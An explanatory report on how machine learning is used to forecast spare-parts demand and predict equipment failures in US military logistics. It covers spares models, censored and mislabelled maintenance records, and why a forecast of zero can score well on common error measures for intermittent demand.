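# Machine-Learning Forecasting and Predictive Maintenance in Military Logistics: Reliability and Human Oversight

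## What do armed forces ask machine learning to forecast, and how are the forecasts used?

Military logistics, the work of supplying armed forces and keeping their equipment in repair, depends on forecasts because a spare part may take years to arrive and must be ordered long before the old one fails. The US Air Force has calculated its needs with statistical formulas for decades. It and the other US services are now trying machine learning, in which a program learns from past records and sensor readings which patterns tend to precede a request or a breakdown. Most of the public evidence on how well this works is American.

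Logisticians use machine-learning models to forecast demand and predict failures. A demand forecast estimates how many units of an item people will request over a stated period, such as how many fuel pumps a squadron will request next month. A failure prediction is made for one particular machine, such as the pump on one aircraft. It estimates either whether the machine is about to fail or its remaining useful life, which is the operating time left before it fails or reaches a set limit of wear.

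Adding up each aircraft's chance of a part failing gives the expected demand for that part. If each of 20 aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of losing its pump within 30 days, the squadron should expect two requests for pumps. The actual number might be zero or five, so the squadron has to hold more than two. If a model could predict exactly which pumps would fail, the squadron could carry exactly as many spares as it needed.

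In practice the warnings often come too late for that. According to *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of predictive maintenance by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the lead time for spare parts (the time between ordering a part and receiving it) ranges from days to years. In one of the audit's examples, sensors detected a fault in an Army Apache helicopter's gearbox, and the gearbox might have failed within a few hours. A warning like that can save a crew, but the Army will have a replacement ready only if an earlier demand forecast led it to stock one. Such forecasts are hard to make because most spare parts have intermittent demand, with no requests in most periods and then one or several at irregular intervals.

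Acting on failure predictions also changes the demand planners are trying to forecast. Crews who replace parts early ask for a new part before they have a broken one to send for repair, so requests can rise for a while. GAO reports that the Air Force chose certain components of its KC-135 tanker for predictive maintenance because it had enough of them in stock, but after three years no replacements were left. Demand can also fall if the data show that crews have been replacing a part too often.

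### When to replace a part

GAO uses a tyre to illustrate four approaches to maintenance. Reactive maintenance, which the services also call "run to failure", means waiting until the tyre bursts, which could happen at speed, damaging the suspension and injuring the people inside. Preventive maintenance means replacing the tyre on a schedule, such as every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Condition-based maintenance, in the narrow sense, means measuring the tread and replacing the tyre when the tread wears down to a set limit. Predictive maintenance means replacing the tyre because data indicate that it will soon fail. Maintainers combine sensor readings with the history of other tyres to choose a date, which also lets them do the work where they have technicians.

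The US services use the terms "condition-based maintenance", "condition-based maintenance plus" and "prognostic and predictive maintenance" interchangeably, and GAO counts all of these as predictive maintenance. A programme with one of these names may therefore forecast a great deal or very little. Predictive maintenance does not always require machine learning. For some parts, an alarm set at a fixed level of vibration is enough. A single aircraft may also combine several approaches, with scheduled replacement for one component and run-to-failure for another.

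### From record to decision

Suppose the part is a fuel pump on a fighter. Data on it come from mechanics, who record each removal and repair, and from any sensors the aircraft carries. Someone then has to get the data to an analyst. Army officials told GAO that they had too few portable computers for copying data off vehicles and aircraft, and Navy officials said their ships had little bandwidth for sending it ashore.

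A "materiel manager" is the person or office responsible for demand forecasts for the Air Force as a whole, and computes how many pumps the service needs. Air Force Materiel Command's *Integrated Materiel Management Supply Chain Planning and Execution* (2026) is the current instruction for this work. The manager turns the forecast into a stock target, which normally covers at least the demand expected while new stock is on its way. Where a suitable model exists, the command requires its managers to compute the target from aircraft readiness rather than from each item's demand alone. The manager then subtracts the pumps in stock, those a depot can repair and those already on order, and buys only the shortfall.

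Budgets cut the list further. The Air Force has historically funded about 85% of its stated requirement for weapon system sustainment, which includes spare parts, officials told a House subcommittee in April 2026 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Seeks $3.2 Billion Plus-Up to Improve Aircraft Readiness*). The 2027 budget request would raise that to 93%. In September officials put the service's supply gap at $14 billion (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say*). A more accurate forecast doesn't directly close such a gap, but it can help the service spend the available money on the parts that ground the most aircraft.

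Failure predictions go to maintainers on the flight line. Software flags a pump as likely to fail, and the maintainers decide whether to remove it. The supply system may have no procedure for replacing a pump that still works, because a unit normally hands in a broken part before it gets a new one. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that they had arranged exceptions for pilot projects so that units could turn in parts that were about to fail.

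If the pump fails and there is no spare in stock, the aircraft cannot fly until it gets a replacement. For a deployed unit, a support office in Air Force Materiel Command usually decides which base or depot will send the part. The procedures are in Air Combat Command's *Readiness Spares Package Deployment* (2026), a handbook for units with combat aircraft. Mechanics can also take a working pump from another aircraft that is already grounded, which is called cannibalising.

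### The Aircraft Sustainability Model

A readiness spares package is the kit of parts that a US Air Force unit takes on deployment, meant to keep it self-sufficient for 30 days. The Air Force uses the Aircraft Sustainability Model, a program from the Logistics Management Institute (LMI), to help choose the parts. Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) dates the program to the 1970s. That date is probably too early, or refers to a predecessor, because Slay and King (1987) presented the program as new in *Prototype Aircraft Sustainability Model* and derived it from an older model for peacetime stocks.

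The calculation has four steps, as Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024) outlines them:

1. Predict how many of each part will fail in 30 days, using a Poisson distribution.
2. Compare the failures with the stock on the shelf, which gives the expected number of backorders, or requests that the unit cannot yet meet.
3. Work out how many aircraft will be available, given those backorders.
4. Rank the possible purchases by how much each would add to availability, as a "shopping list".

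The Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is *m* failures in 30 days, the probability of exactly *k* failures is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. For a pump that fails twice in 30 days on average, with no repair or resupply during the month, this gives:

| Spare pumps in the kit | Chance that they cover every failure | Average number of pumps short at day 30 |
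|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.01 |

If the squadron packs only the average number, two, it will run short about one month in three. The estimates are also only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate them. If the true average at the deployed site is four, five spares are enough in only 79% of months. Failures that come in clusters, for example from a bad batch of pumps, violate the assumption of independence, and the squadron then needs more spares than the table shows.

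The third step is needed because an aircraft has many parts, so the small difference between 95% and 98% for one part adds up across the aircraft. In a simplified example, a squadron has 20 aircraft, each with 100 different parts that all behave like the pump, and every shortage falls on an aircraft at random. With five spares of each part, about 89% of the aircraft would be free of shortages at the end of the month, compared with about 69% with four.

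Cannibalisation changes this calculation considerably. If mechanics concentrate the missing parts on as few aircraft as possible, one aircraft can lack ten different parts while nine others fly. Slay and King assumed full cannibalisation in their prototype. In the account in Aerospace & Defense Technology, every backordered part leaves an aircraft unable to fly its missions, which is closer to the case where shortages fall on aircraft at random. If mechanics lack the time to swap parts, assuming full cannibalisation makes a thinly stocked kit look safer than it is.

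The last step compares purchases by what they achieve per dollar. A fifth pump at $10,000 reduces the average shortage by 0.053 pumps, or about 5.3 per million dollars spent. Suppose a radar unit costs $50,000 and fails once in five months. Its first spare reduces the average shortage by 0.18, or 3.6 per million, so the fifth pump ranks above it. The real program measures the gain in aircraft rather than parts, but it ranks purchases in the same way, and the planner buys from the top of the list until the money runs out. Older methods set a separate target for each item, often a fill rate, the share of requests met on time from stock. *Aircraft Sustainability Model (ASM®) Sparing Model*, LMI's description of its own product, puts the typical saving over these item-by-item methods at 20 to 30% of the cost of the inventory.

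People supply the inputs to the computation and review its results. Under Air Combat Command's handbook of May 2026, a deploying unit asks the 635th Supply Chain Operations Wing for a computation 50 to 60 days before it leaves. The unit supplies the number of aircraft, the planned sorties (flights), their length and the period to cover. It then reviews the results, checks which parts are already in store at the destination and adjusts the quantities. The headquarters branch that manages the kits reviews them every year. None of these steps will correct a wrong estimate of how much the unit will fly, however good the failure model is.

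*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, tested machine-learning models on records of the A-10C attack aircraft. It recommended that the Air Force use machine learning to replace only the Poisson prediction in the first step, and keep the existing software for deciding which parts to send from which depot to which base. The main reason was that dividing a part's failures among many bases and depots leaves too few in each place to learn from. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but a part that fails twice a year at a base still produces only two records a year there.

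### Austere sites and the cost of errors

Planners call a site austere when it has little storage, long waits for resupply, weak communications and few specialists, all of which matter to a forecast. The kit has to fit on the pallets that transport planners allot to it. Some sites have no connection to the Air Force's supply system, and Air Combat Command advises supply staff bound for forward sites to pack a laptop, paper forms, an order log, pens and pencils. These staff coordinate urgent requests through a main operating base and send parts that need repair back there. GAO notes that when a specialised part breaks in a remote place, the service may have to pay to deliver both a replacement and the people who can fit it.

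Under these conditions, leaving out a needed part is usually the most expensive mistake in stocking a kit. A missing pump worth a few thousand dollars can ground an aircraft worth tens of millions until the next delivery. Availability can fall very low in an old fleet such as the C-5, the Air Force's largest transport. In April 2026, only 37% of C-5s could perform at least one of their core missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leaders*. The service's chief of staff linked the low rate to a request for money to buy parts and maintain the aircraft.

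An excess part ties up money and pallet space, and another base may have needed it. Inventory theory has a standard rule for weighing this against a shortage. If being one short costs *S* and having one left over costs *L*, the unit should carry the smallest number of spares whose chance of covering demand is at least S / (S + L). For the pump in the table, the rule gives four spares if a shortage costs between 6 and 18 times as much as a leftover, and five if it costs between 18 and 59 times as much. The best stock is therefore well above the average demand. Forecast bias, the average signed error, shows whether forecasts run too high or too low. For rare failures, Zhang and colleagues suggest deliberately training models to err on the high side, which only makes sense while there is money for the extra parts and room to carry them without displacing something else.

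A model that predicts equipment failures can miss a real failure or warn of one that would not have happened. A missed failure can delay a departure or, at worst, kill a crew. A false warning can lead to a needless removal, which wastes labour, takes a good part out of service and, at a remote site, may use up the only spare. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are correct, and the detection rate is the share of real failures that it warns of in time to act. According to GAO, one airline claims that more than 95% of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. This figure measures precision and does not include failures that occurred without a prompt.

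The precision a unit needs depends on the part. Suppose an early replacement costs $20,000 and a failure in flight costs $2 million, the amount of property damage at which the US military counts an accident as serious. Replacing the part is then worthwhile whenever its chance of failure exceeds 1%, even though most parts removed at that risk would have lasted. The same policy would waste work if applied to a cabin light. Without knowing these costs, a commander can learn little from a vendor's single accuracy figure about whether to act on the model's predictions.

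### Adoption by late 2026

The US Defense Department first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had pilot projects on many systems but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. By the summer of 2026 the Air Force had made some further progress, but its officials said most of their AI efforts in maintenance and supply were still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. Predictive software was helping to maintain engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and the service was testing tools to identify the parts most likely to ground F-16 fighters. It planned to bring AI into B-52 maintenance within a year. The officials all aimed to give maintainers and logisticians better information while leaving the decisions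 to them.

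## Why are military maintenance and supply records hard to learn from?

The tools that the Air Force is testing on its F-16s have to learn from records that mechanics and supply staff made for other purposes. In 1983, GAO's *The Air Force Can Improve Its Maintenance Information Systems* reported that the service's maintenance data were incomplete, inaccurate and late, as earlier studies had also found. Most parts also seldom fail, so even perfect records would contain few examples of those failures.

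### Rare failures

If a squadron has flown 300 hours with a new type of pump and none has failed, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. If pumps fail at an average rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 hours, that limit is one failure per 100 hours. If the squadron plans to fly 500 hours next month, the average number of failures to expect could be anywhere from zero to five. If the average is five, the squadron would need nine spares for a 95% chance of covering every failure.

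Narrowing the range takes a long time. To show that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, the squadron would have to fly 30,000 hours without a failure, which would take five years at 500 hours a month. The rarity of failures also makes a model hard to test. A model that catches all ten failures in a test may still miss a quarter of failures in service, because a model with a true detection rate of 74% would catch ten out of ten about one time in 20.

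Dividing the records leaves even fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a fleet has had 200 failures of one kind of pump. Ten bases would then average 20 failures each. If an analyst also separates the records by two aircraft variants and five pump versions, each group averages only two.

| Failures recorded | 95% range for the true average | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 173 to 230 | 1.3 |
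| 20 | 12 to 31 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |

More frequent sensor readings do little to help. Navy officials told GAO that they had increased the frequency of some readings from once an hour to once a second. The 3,600-fold increase may show in more detail how a fault develops, but it doesn't give a model any more failures to learn from.

Rare cases are a problem even in very large collections of records. In *From description to code*, Anand and Keefer (2022) studied more than a million maintenance records from the C-17 transport. Mechanics give each job a "work unit code", five characters that identify the component they worked on. The records contained 2,203 different codes, and 1,591 of them appeared fewer than 100 times. Anand and Keefer trained a program to infer the code from the mechanic's notes, and it matched the recorded code about 70% of the time. When they left out the rare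 codes, the figure rose to 89%. Adding a second program, trained only on the rare codes, brought the figure for all codes to 90%.

### Parts removed before they fail

Suppose a unit installs ten pumps and replaces any that reach 1,000 flight hours. Four fail, at 300, 500, 700 and 900 hours, and mechanics remove the other six in working order at 1,000 hours. The records of those six are censored, meaning nobody knows how long the pumps would have lasted. Records of parts that are still running are censored too.

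Survival analysis, which Zhang and colleagues suggest for parts with rare failures, makes use of both kinds of record. Let f(t) be the probability density of failing at age *t*, and S(t) the probability of lasting beyond *t*. Each failed pump contributes f(t) at the age when it failed, and each working pump contributes S(t) at the age when mechanics removed it. The likelihood of the whole set of records is the product:

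L = f(300) × f(500) × f(700) × f(900) × S(1,000)^6

If the failure rate is a constant λ, then f(t) = λe^(−λt) and S(t) = e^(−λt). The likelihood becomes λ^4 × e^(−8,400λ), where 8,400 is the total number of hours on all ten pumps. It is highest when λ = 4/8,400, or one failure per 2,100 hours. Cruder methods give much shorter lives:

| Method | Estimated average life | Share of pumps it implies will last 1,000 hours |
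|---|---|---|
| Average the four failures and ignore the rest | 600 hours | 19% |
| Count every removal as a failure | 840 hours | 30% |
| Survival likelihood | 2,100 hours | 62% |

Six of the ten pumps lasted 1,000 hours, so only the survival estimate fits the records. A planner who used the first method would buy more than three times as many pumps as the unit needed to replace those that failed.

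The survival estimate is still uncertain. With four failures, the 95% range for the average life runs from about 820 to 7,700 hours. No pump has flown past 1,000 hours, so the records would not show it if they all began to wear out at 1,100, which an engineer would need to know before extending the replacement interval. Other formulas allow the failure rate to rise with age, but an analyst would have to estimate the rise from the same ten pumps.

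The recorded hours may also be wrong. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements, and Navy and Marine Corps maintainers had similar concerns. If a pilot logs 1.2 hours for each hour flown, the failure rate per recorded hour is 17% lower than the rate per hour flown. The Army was trying to correct this by taking flight hours from the aircraft's sensors.

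### How predictive maintenance changes the next model's data

Survival analysis normally assumes that when a part is removed is unrelated to how soon it would have failed. Replacing every pump at 1,000 hours satisfies this assumption. Predictive maintenance violates it because mechanics remove the parts that seem closest to failure.

Suppose a model correctly predicts all four pump failures, and mechanics replace each of those pumps 20 hours before it would have failed. The ten pumps now fly a total of 8,320 hours with no failures. If the analyst treats the removals as ordinary censored records, the estimated failure rate is zero. Even the upper limit from the rule of three, one failure per 2,800 hours, is below the pumps' earlier rate of one per 2,100 hours. A manager could conclude that the pumps had become reliable and cancel the monitoring that prevented the failures.

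Once a predictive tool is in use, sensor readings that used to precede a breakdown precede a routine removal instead, and the next failure model may learn that they are harmless. The Navy told GAO that episodes of oxygen deprivation, pressure loss and similar problems among F/A-18 crews fell by about 80% after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. If that is right, a successor to the tool has about a fifth as many new cases to learn from.

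A bench test can't always show whether a warning was right. In DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026), Lieutenant General William Swan, the Marine Corps' head of aviation, described the usual practice, in which mechanics hand in a broken part and the repairer tests it and confirms that it is broken. If a warning leads mechanics to remove a pump 20 hours before it would have failed, the pump may pass that test, and its record will look the same as that of a false alarm.

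Repairers can recover some of the lost information by dismantling parts that mechanics removed early and measuring the wear, if someone recorded which removals followed a warning. A service can also run a model on live data and record its advice without acting on it, which is called shadow running. This carries little risk for a cabin light, but no commander would let a helicopter gearbox fail in order to collect data. After a successful programme, the most dangerous failures will therefore be among those with the least new data.

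### Wrong labels

Errors in maintenance records can give a model wrong labels, which are the answers attached to each training example, such as "pump, failed". Specialists consulted by Anand and Keefer estimated that the coded fields in C-17 records were right only 60% of the time. Falen, an official at Robins Air Force Base, said that roughly half of the Air Force's maintenance data is poorly coded (*Smart Data Cleanser for Just-In-Time Maintenance Risk Discovery*). Both figures are expert judgements rather than measured error rates, and Falen was promoting a tool to correct the codes.

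Even a low error rate can make the records of a rare failure unreliable. Suppose a fleet has 20 real pump failures and 10,000 tyre changes. If mechanics mistakenly enter the pump failure code for one in every 500 tyre changes, half of the records under that code will be about tyres.

Some errors in maintenance records are deliberate. *Improving Maintenance Data Collection via Point-of-Maintenance (POMX) Implementation* (Cone, 2006) describes surveys from 1986 and 1991 in which Air Force maintainers estimated that about 10% of entries were intentionally false. In 1986, the most common reason was pressure from supervisors to account for every working hour. In 1991, some respondents said that the computer had rejected the correct information, so they entered something false to close the job. The Air Force later let mechanics at Randolph Air Force Base enter data on laptops beside the aircraft.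 Cone compared two years of error rates before the change with two years after it and found no significant improvement.

Mechanics' written notes tend to be more accurate than their codes, but they are hard for a program to read. A typical C-17 entry is "R2 LT tire IAW TO-001-8327", which means the mechanic removed and replaced the left tyre in accordance with a numbered technical order. In a sample of about 220,000 records, 58% of the distinct words were not English words. Many were acronyms, codes or misspellings.

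Deciding what counts as a failure also takes judgement. The Brazilian Air Force's defect forms mix breakdowns with cleaning, tests and expired items, so its engineers sort them by hand. In *Use of Machine-Learning Techniques Based on Python Language Code to Classify Failure*, de Almeida (2023) removed duplicates from ten sets of these forms, which cut 123,798 rows to 32,124. Many of the duplicates arose because the database stored a separate row for each way of tracking a part, such as flight hours and landings. In the sorting that followed, a leak counted as a failure but a tyre worn to its limit did not. That rule makes sense for measuring reliability, but a demand forecast has to include the tyre, because the unit still needs a new one.

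When mechanics can't find a fault, they sometimes replace the part most likely to be causing it, then the next most likely, until the problem goes away. Maintainers of the C-130J transport call this "swaptronics" (Roza, 2026, *How airmen are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance*). In one case they replaced every part in a system. If they change four parts to fix one fault, a model that treats each removal as a failure will count three failures that never happened.

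Testing a removed part doesn't always show whether it was faulty. Repairers use the term "no fault found" when a system-level test indicates a failure but they cannot find one, according to Ungar's *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events*. The part may be good and the real fault in the wiring, or the part may fail only intermittently, such as when it vibrates in flight. The US Defense Department spends about $2 billion a year removing and replacing such parts, according to NCMS, a manufacturing research consortium, but that figure doesn't show what share of removals were unnecessary.

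Supply records have a different weakness. They show what units ordered, not necessarily what they needed. A unit that expects to wait a year for a pump may patch up the old one or take one from another aircraft, and the records then understate the need. Or it may order two to be safe, and the records overstate it. For the C-130, analysts could not directly connect maintenance records to supply records because no formal list matched work unit codes to the part numbers used in supply. MERC's *AirBERT* used a language-processing program to match the codes and part numbers by their descriptions.

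Similar programs can correct codes. JAIC (2020), then the Defense Department's AI centre, reported that its tool had corrected more than 400,000 past entries for H-60 helicopters and could suggest codes to mechanics as they typed. The accuracy of such tools is hard to measure when the test records also contain errors. If only 60% of the recorded codes are right, a program that agrees with 90% of them can be right at most 70% of the time. To reach 70%, it would have to match every correct code and supply the right one in the 10% of cases where it disagrees. The other 30% of its codes would repeat errors in the records.

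Language models have improved greatly since then, though no model can recover a fault that the mechanic didn't write down. The workflow in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) uses a language model to correct and enrich 16,316 civilian records, and keeps what the technician observed separate from what the model inferred so that engineers can check the model's output. There is less evidence from aviation. According to *The record is part of the task* (2026), most evaluations there use public safety reports that analysts have already labelled, which differ from the records that operators hold.

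### Access to the data

Air Force maintenance databases track jobs well, but they weren't designed for studying past failures or training AI. Zhang and colleagues had to extract their A-10C data by hand, using scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean it. Doing the same for several types of aircraft might be unrealistic without automation, according to Aerospace & Defense Technology. Colonel Robert Petersen, who heads aviation sustainment for the Marine Corps, told DefenseScoop that the service had large amounts of F-35 data it couldn't use meaningfully. The Marine Corps began cataloguing the aircraft's parts in 2022.

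The manufacturer may control the most useful data. A retired maintainer told Roza that when the Air Force bought the C-130J, it did not buy access to detailed system data because it believed the aircraft could essentially diagnose itself. Warnings then showed that something was wrong but not what. Airmen have since built their own tool for reading the fault data, and Roza attributes $180 million in savings to it. Lockheed Martin's tool for the same aircraft uses data from almost 3 million flight hours, according to the company's *HercFusion* (2024). A manufacturer with many customers can pool more data than most of them could collect alone.

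Contracts determine what a military service may do with maintenance data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) reports that US weapon programmes do not always plan for the data rights they need. These rights set out how the Defense Department may use and share a contractor's intellectual property, including technical data and manuals. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) examines the department's $13.7 billion plan to improve F-35 readiness. According to defence-industry.eu's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*, the plan does not address the military's lack of access to contractor-owned data needed for independent repairs. An analyst may need these repair data as well as sensor readings to work out what a fault code means.

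Deployment creates further gaps in the records. Officials told GAO that, besides the shortages of bandwidth and portable computers, obsolete memory cards may limit how much data the sensors on Army aircraft can collect. A unit without a connection may keep paper records and enter them later, if at all. The missing records therefore come disproportionately from remote sites, where a wrong forecast does the most harm. Hardly any records exist from a major war.

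### Methods for scarce data

Pooling records from several fleets or bases, as Lockheed Martin's tool does, gives a larger sample. But pooling assumes either that the same part fails at the same rate everywhere or that the model includes whatever changes the rate, such as sand, salt or flight length. If neither is true, the pooled rate will be too high for some bases and too low for others.

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise between pooling all the bases' records and treating each base separately. It estimates a typical failure rate and how much bases differ from it, then adjusts the estimate for each base as that base's own records accumulate. Suppose the other bases average one failure per 1,000 hours, and vary enough that their records carry as much weight as two failures in 2,000 hours at the base being estimated. The estimated rate for that base is (2 + its failures) / (2,000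 + its hours).

| Record at the base | Rate from that record alone | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 hours | Zero | One per 1,150 hours |
| 3 failures in 300 hours | One per 100 hours | One per 460 hours |
| 30 failures in 3,000 hours | One per 100 hours | One per 156 hours |

Combining a base's records with those of other bases keeps it from stocking nothing after a lucky month or far too much after an unlucky one. The model assumes that the base is similar enough to the others for their records to be relevant. At a new desert site where pumps fail every 100 hours, after the first 300 hours the model would forecast only about a fifth of the actual failures. Planners who know a site is unusual should give the other bases less weight from the start.

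With transfer learning, developers train a model on equipment that has plenty of records, then adjust it with the few records available for another type. This works if the early signs of failure look similar in both types. If they don't, it can make predictions worse, and developers may not notice when they have only a handful of failures to test on. Even for the easier task of correcting codes, the Army's special operations aviation regiment paid for a separate adaptation of the H-60 tool for its MH-47 and MH-6 helicopters, according to JAIC.

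Simulation can help when equipment has no service history. The US Navy's Columbia-class submarine programme compares plans for operating and maintaining the boats using simulations that jump from one event to the next, such as the start or end of a repair period (Baker, Bradley and colleagues, *Improving System Sustainment Through an Integrated Modeling Schema Coupled With Effective Execution*, 2025). Such a simulation can show what would follow from a given failure rate, but the rate itself has to come from measurements or assumptions. Simulating more pump failures adds no information about real pumps beyond those inputs.

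Those assumptions can still be useful if they come from sound engineering. Engineers may know from laboratory tests how quickly a crack grows under a given load, or at what temperature a seal begins to break down. They can use this knowledge to choose which sensor readings a model should examine, or to reject a forecast that is physically impossible. This works only if they have identified how the part fails in service. A model of normal bearing wear, for example, will not predict a failure caused by poor installation.

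## How accurately can learned models forecast demand for parts?

In tests on military parts, learned models have sometimes forecast demand more accurately than an average of past demand, and sometimes less accurately. The result can depend on how error is measured, because a forecast of no demand scores best on some common measures.

### Forecasts from a part's own history

Suppose a base requests three pumps every six months and none in between. A 12-month moving average, the mean of the last 12 months' demand, forecasts 6/12, or 0.5 pumps a month. A four-month moving average alternates between 0.75 and zero, depending on whether the last four months include a request.

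Exponential smoothing gives recent months more weight without dropping the older ones. Each month the planner computes:

new forecast = α × latest demand + (1 − α) × old forecast

The smoothing constant, α, lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the forecast for the pump peaks at 0.64 just after a request and falls to 0.38 just before the next one, so it is lowest in the sixth month, when the base needs its pumps.

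Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2020), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, trace the usual remedy to Croston's work in the early 1970s. Croston's method smooths the size of the requests and the interval between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval. For the pump, the forecast is 3/6, or 0.5 a month, both before and after each request.

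Both averages change only when a request arrives. If the next request for three pumps comes after 12 months instead of six, the smoothed interval becomes 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 6, or 6.6 months, and the forecast falls to 0.45. Until that request arrives, the forecast stays at 0.5, so a part that nobody uses keeps its old forecast indefinitely. A later method by Teunter, Syntetos and Babai avoids this by updating a smoothed probability of a request every month, so the forecast declines during a long gap.

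Croston's forecasts also tend to be too high when the intervals vary. If the interval is equally likely to be four months or eight, the average is six, which gives 0.5 pumps a month. But dividing three pumps by each interval gives 3/4 and 3/8, which average 0.56. The smoothed interval varies less than the individual intervals do, but dividing by it still tends to make the forecast too high. Syntetos and Boylan correct for this by multiplying the forecast by (1 − α/2). With α = 0.1, the forecast for the pump becomes 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. That would be three pumps too low over ten years, because this pump's demand is perfectly regular, which is rare in real parts.

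### Learned models

Gradient-boosted trees start from a table with one row for each part in each month. The columns might hold the demand in each of the past 12 months, the time since the last request and the planned flying hours. The program begins with a crude forecast, such as 0.5 for every row. It then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that groups rows with similar errors. Suppose one group contains the rows with over 400 planned flying hours and more than five months since the last request, and demand in that group averages one pump more than forecast. The program adds a fraction of that difference, say a tenth, which raises the group's forecast to 0.6. It builds the next tree on the remaining errors, and may repeat this hundreds of times. One set of trees can cover thousands of parts, so the forecast for a part with only two past requests also uses the records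 of other parts.

Renewal models treat the gap between requests as a random length of time, drawn afresh after each request. In the simplest version, the chance of a request is the same every month, such as one in six. Other versions let the chance rise with time since the last request, which suits parts that wear out, or let it fall, which suits requests that come in clusters.

Türkmen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, combined renewal models with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward numbers that summarise the earlier steps. The network replaces Croston's smoothing formula. After each request, it takes the latest gap and size and estimates the average gap and size to expect next. The program then simulates 250 possible futures. If total demand is four pumps or fewer in 225 of them, four pumps should be enough 90% of the time.

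A network like this can learn patterns that an average hides, such as gaps that alternate between four and 16 periods. But when Türkmen and colleagues tested one on simulated demand with exactly this pattern, its root mean squared error was less than 1% lower than that of a simple renewal model. They used a very small network and did not tune it, so a larger, tuned network might have reduced the error further.

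Pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, take data sharing further. They are large networks trained on many unrelated series, such as electricity use and shop sales. A planner can enter a pump's demand history and get a forecast without training anything. This is attractive for parts with few records, although the model then has little history on which to base its forecast. The training data may include well-known public datasets, so a test on a fleet's own unpublished records is more convincing.

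### Why a forecast of zero can look accurate

Suppose a tester compares three constant forecasts for the same pump, which has an average demand of 0.5 a month.

| Monthly forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Forecast for a year (actual demand: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 12 |

A forecast of zero has the smallest absolute error because it is exactly right in five months out of six. The median minimises absolute error, and it is zero for any part with no demand in more than half of the months. The mean minimises squared error, so a forecast of 0.5 scores best on that measure. But forecasts of zero and one have the same squared error, even though forecasting zero leaves the base with no pumps and forecasting one leaves it with six too many a year.

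Percentage error works even less well. It divides each month's error by that month's demand, so a forecast of 0.5 is 83% too low when the base requests three pumps. In the other five months demand is zero, so the percentage can't be calculated. According to Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues' *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013), many commercial programs leave those months out. A forecast of three pumps every month would then have a 0% error, even though the base would order 36 pumps a year instead of the six it needs.

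Scaled errors allow a tester to average results for bolts and engines, which units request in very different numbers. The mean absolute scaled error divides a method's average absolute error by the average month-to-month change in the earlier records, which is also the average error of a planner who always forecasts last month's demand. The average change for the pump is one, so the forecast of 0.5 scores 0.83, which is better than using last month's figure. A forecast of zero has a still lower error, at 0.5.

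Prestwich and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulations of 100,000 periods. When demand occurred in a fifth of the periods and was nearly always for a single item, forecasting zero had a 37% smaller absolute error than Croston's method but a larger squared error. They recommend comparing forecasts with the underlying average demand instead of each period's actual demand. Croston's method did much better than forecasting zero on that measure. Testers know the average in a simulation but have to estimate it for a real part. Prestwich and colleagues also assumed from the start that a good measure should rank Croston's method above exponential smoothing, so their results do not show that Croston's is the better method.

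Probabilistic scores test the range of a forecast as well as its centre. The P90 loss tests the level that demand should stay within 90% of the time. Each part requested above that level adds nine points to the loss, and each part by which demand falls below it adds one. If the level is four pumps and the base requests six, the two missing pumps add 18 points, while a request for one pump leaves three over and adds three points. This matches the stocking rule for a unit that considers a shortage nine times as bad as a leftover. The P50 loss weighs the two equally, so, like absolute error, it can favour a forecast of zero.

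### Royal Air Force parts

Researchers often test these methods on a public dataset of 5,000 aerospace parts from Britain's Royal Air Force, with 84 months of demand for each. The average part had demand in only 8.5 of those months. The average request was for 14 units, but sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 49.

Türkmen and colleagues trained their models on the first 78 months and forecast the last six. They also tested "static" renewal models, in which the chance of demand is the same every month. One used a Poisson distribution for request sizes, and another used a negative binomial distribution, which makes very large requests more likely. Lower figures are better in all three columns.

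| Method | Root mean squared error | Scaled squared error | P90 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast zero | 16.79 | 1.42 | Not reported |
| Croston | 16.55 | 1.78 | Not reported |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 16.54 | 1.77 | Not reported |
| Static model, Poisson sizes | 16.56 | 1.82 | 2.88 |
| Static model, negative binomial sizes | 16.54 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| Recurrent network, negative binomial sizes | 16.63 | 1.76 | 2.41 |

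In the first column, Croston's method beats a forecast of zero by just 1.4%. In the second, a forecast of zero beats every other method, probably because the scaled measure gives rarely requested parts as much weight as the others. If demand arrived at random at the average rate, about half of the parts would have no demand in the six test months, and a forecast of zero would be exactly right for them.

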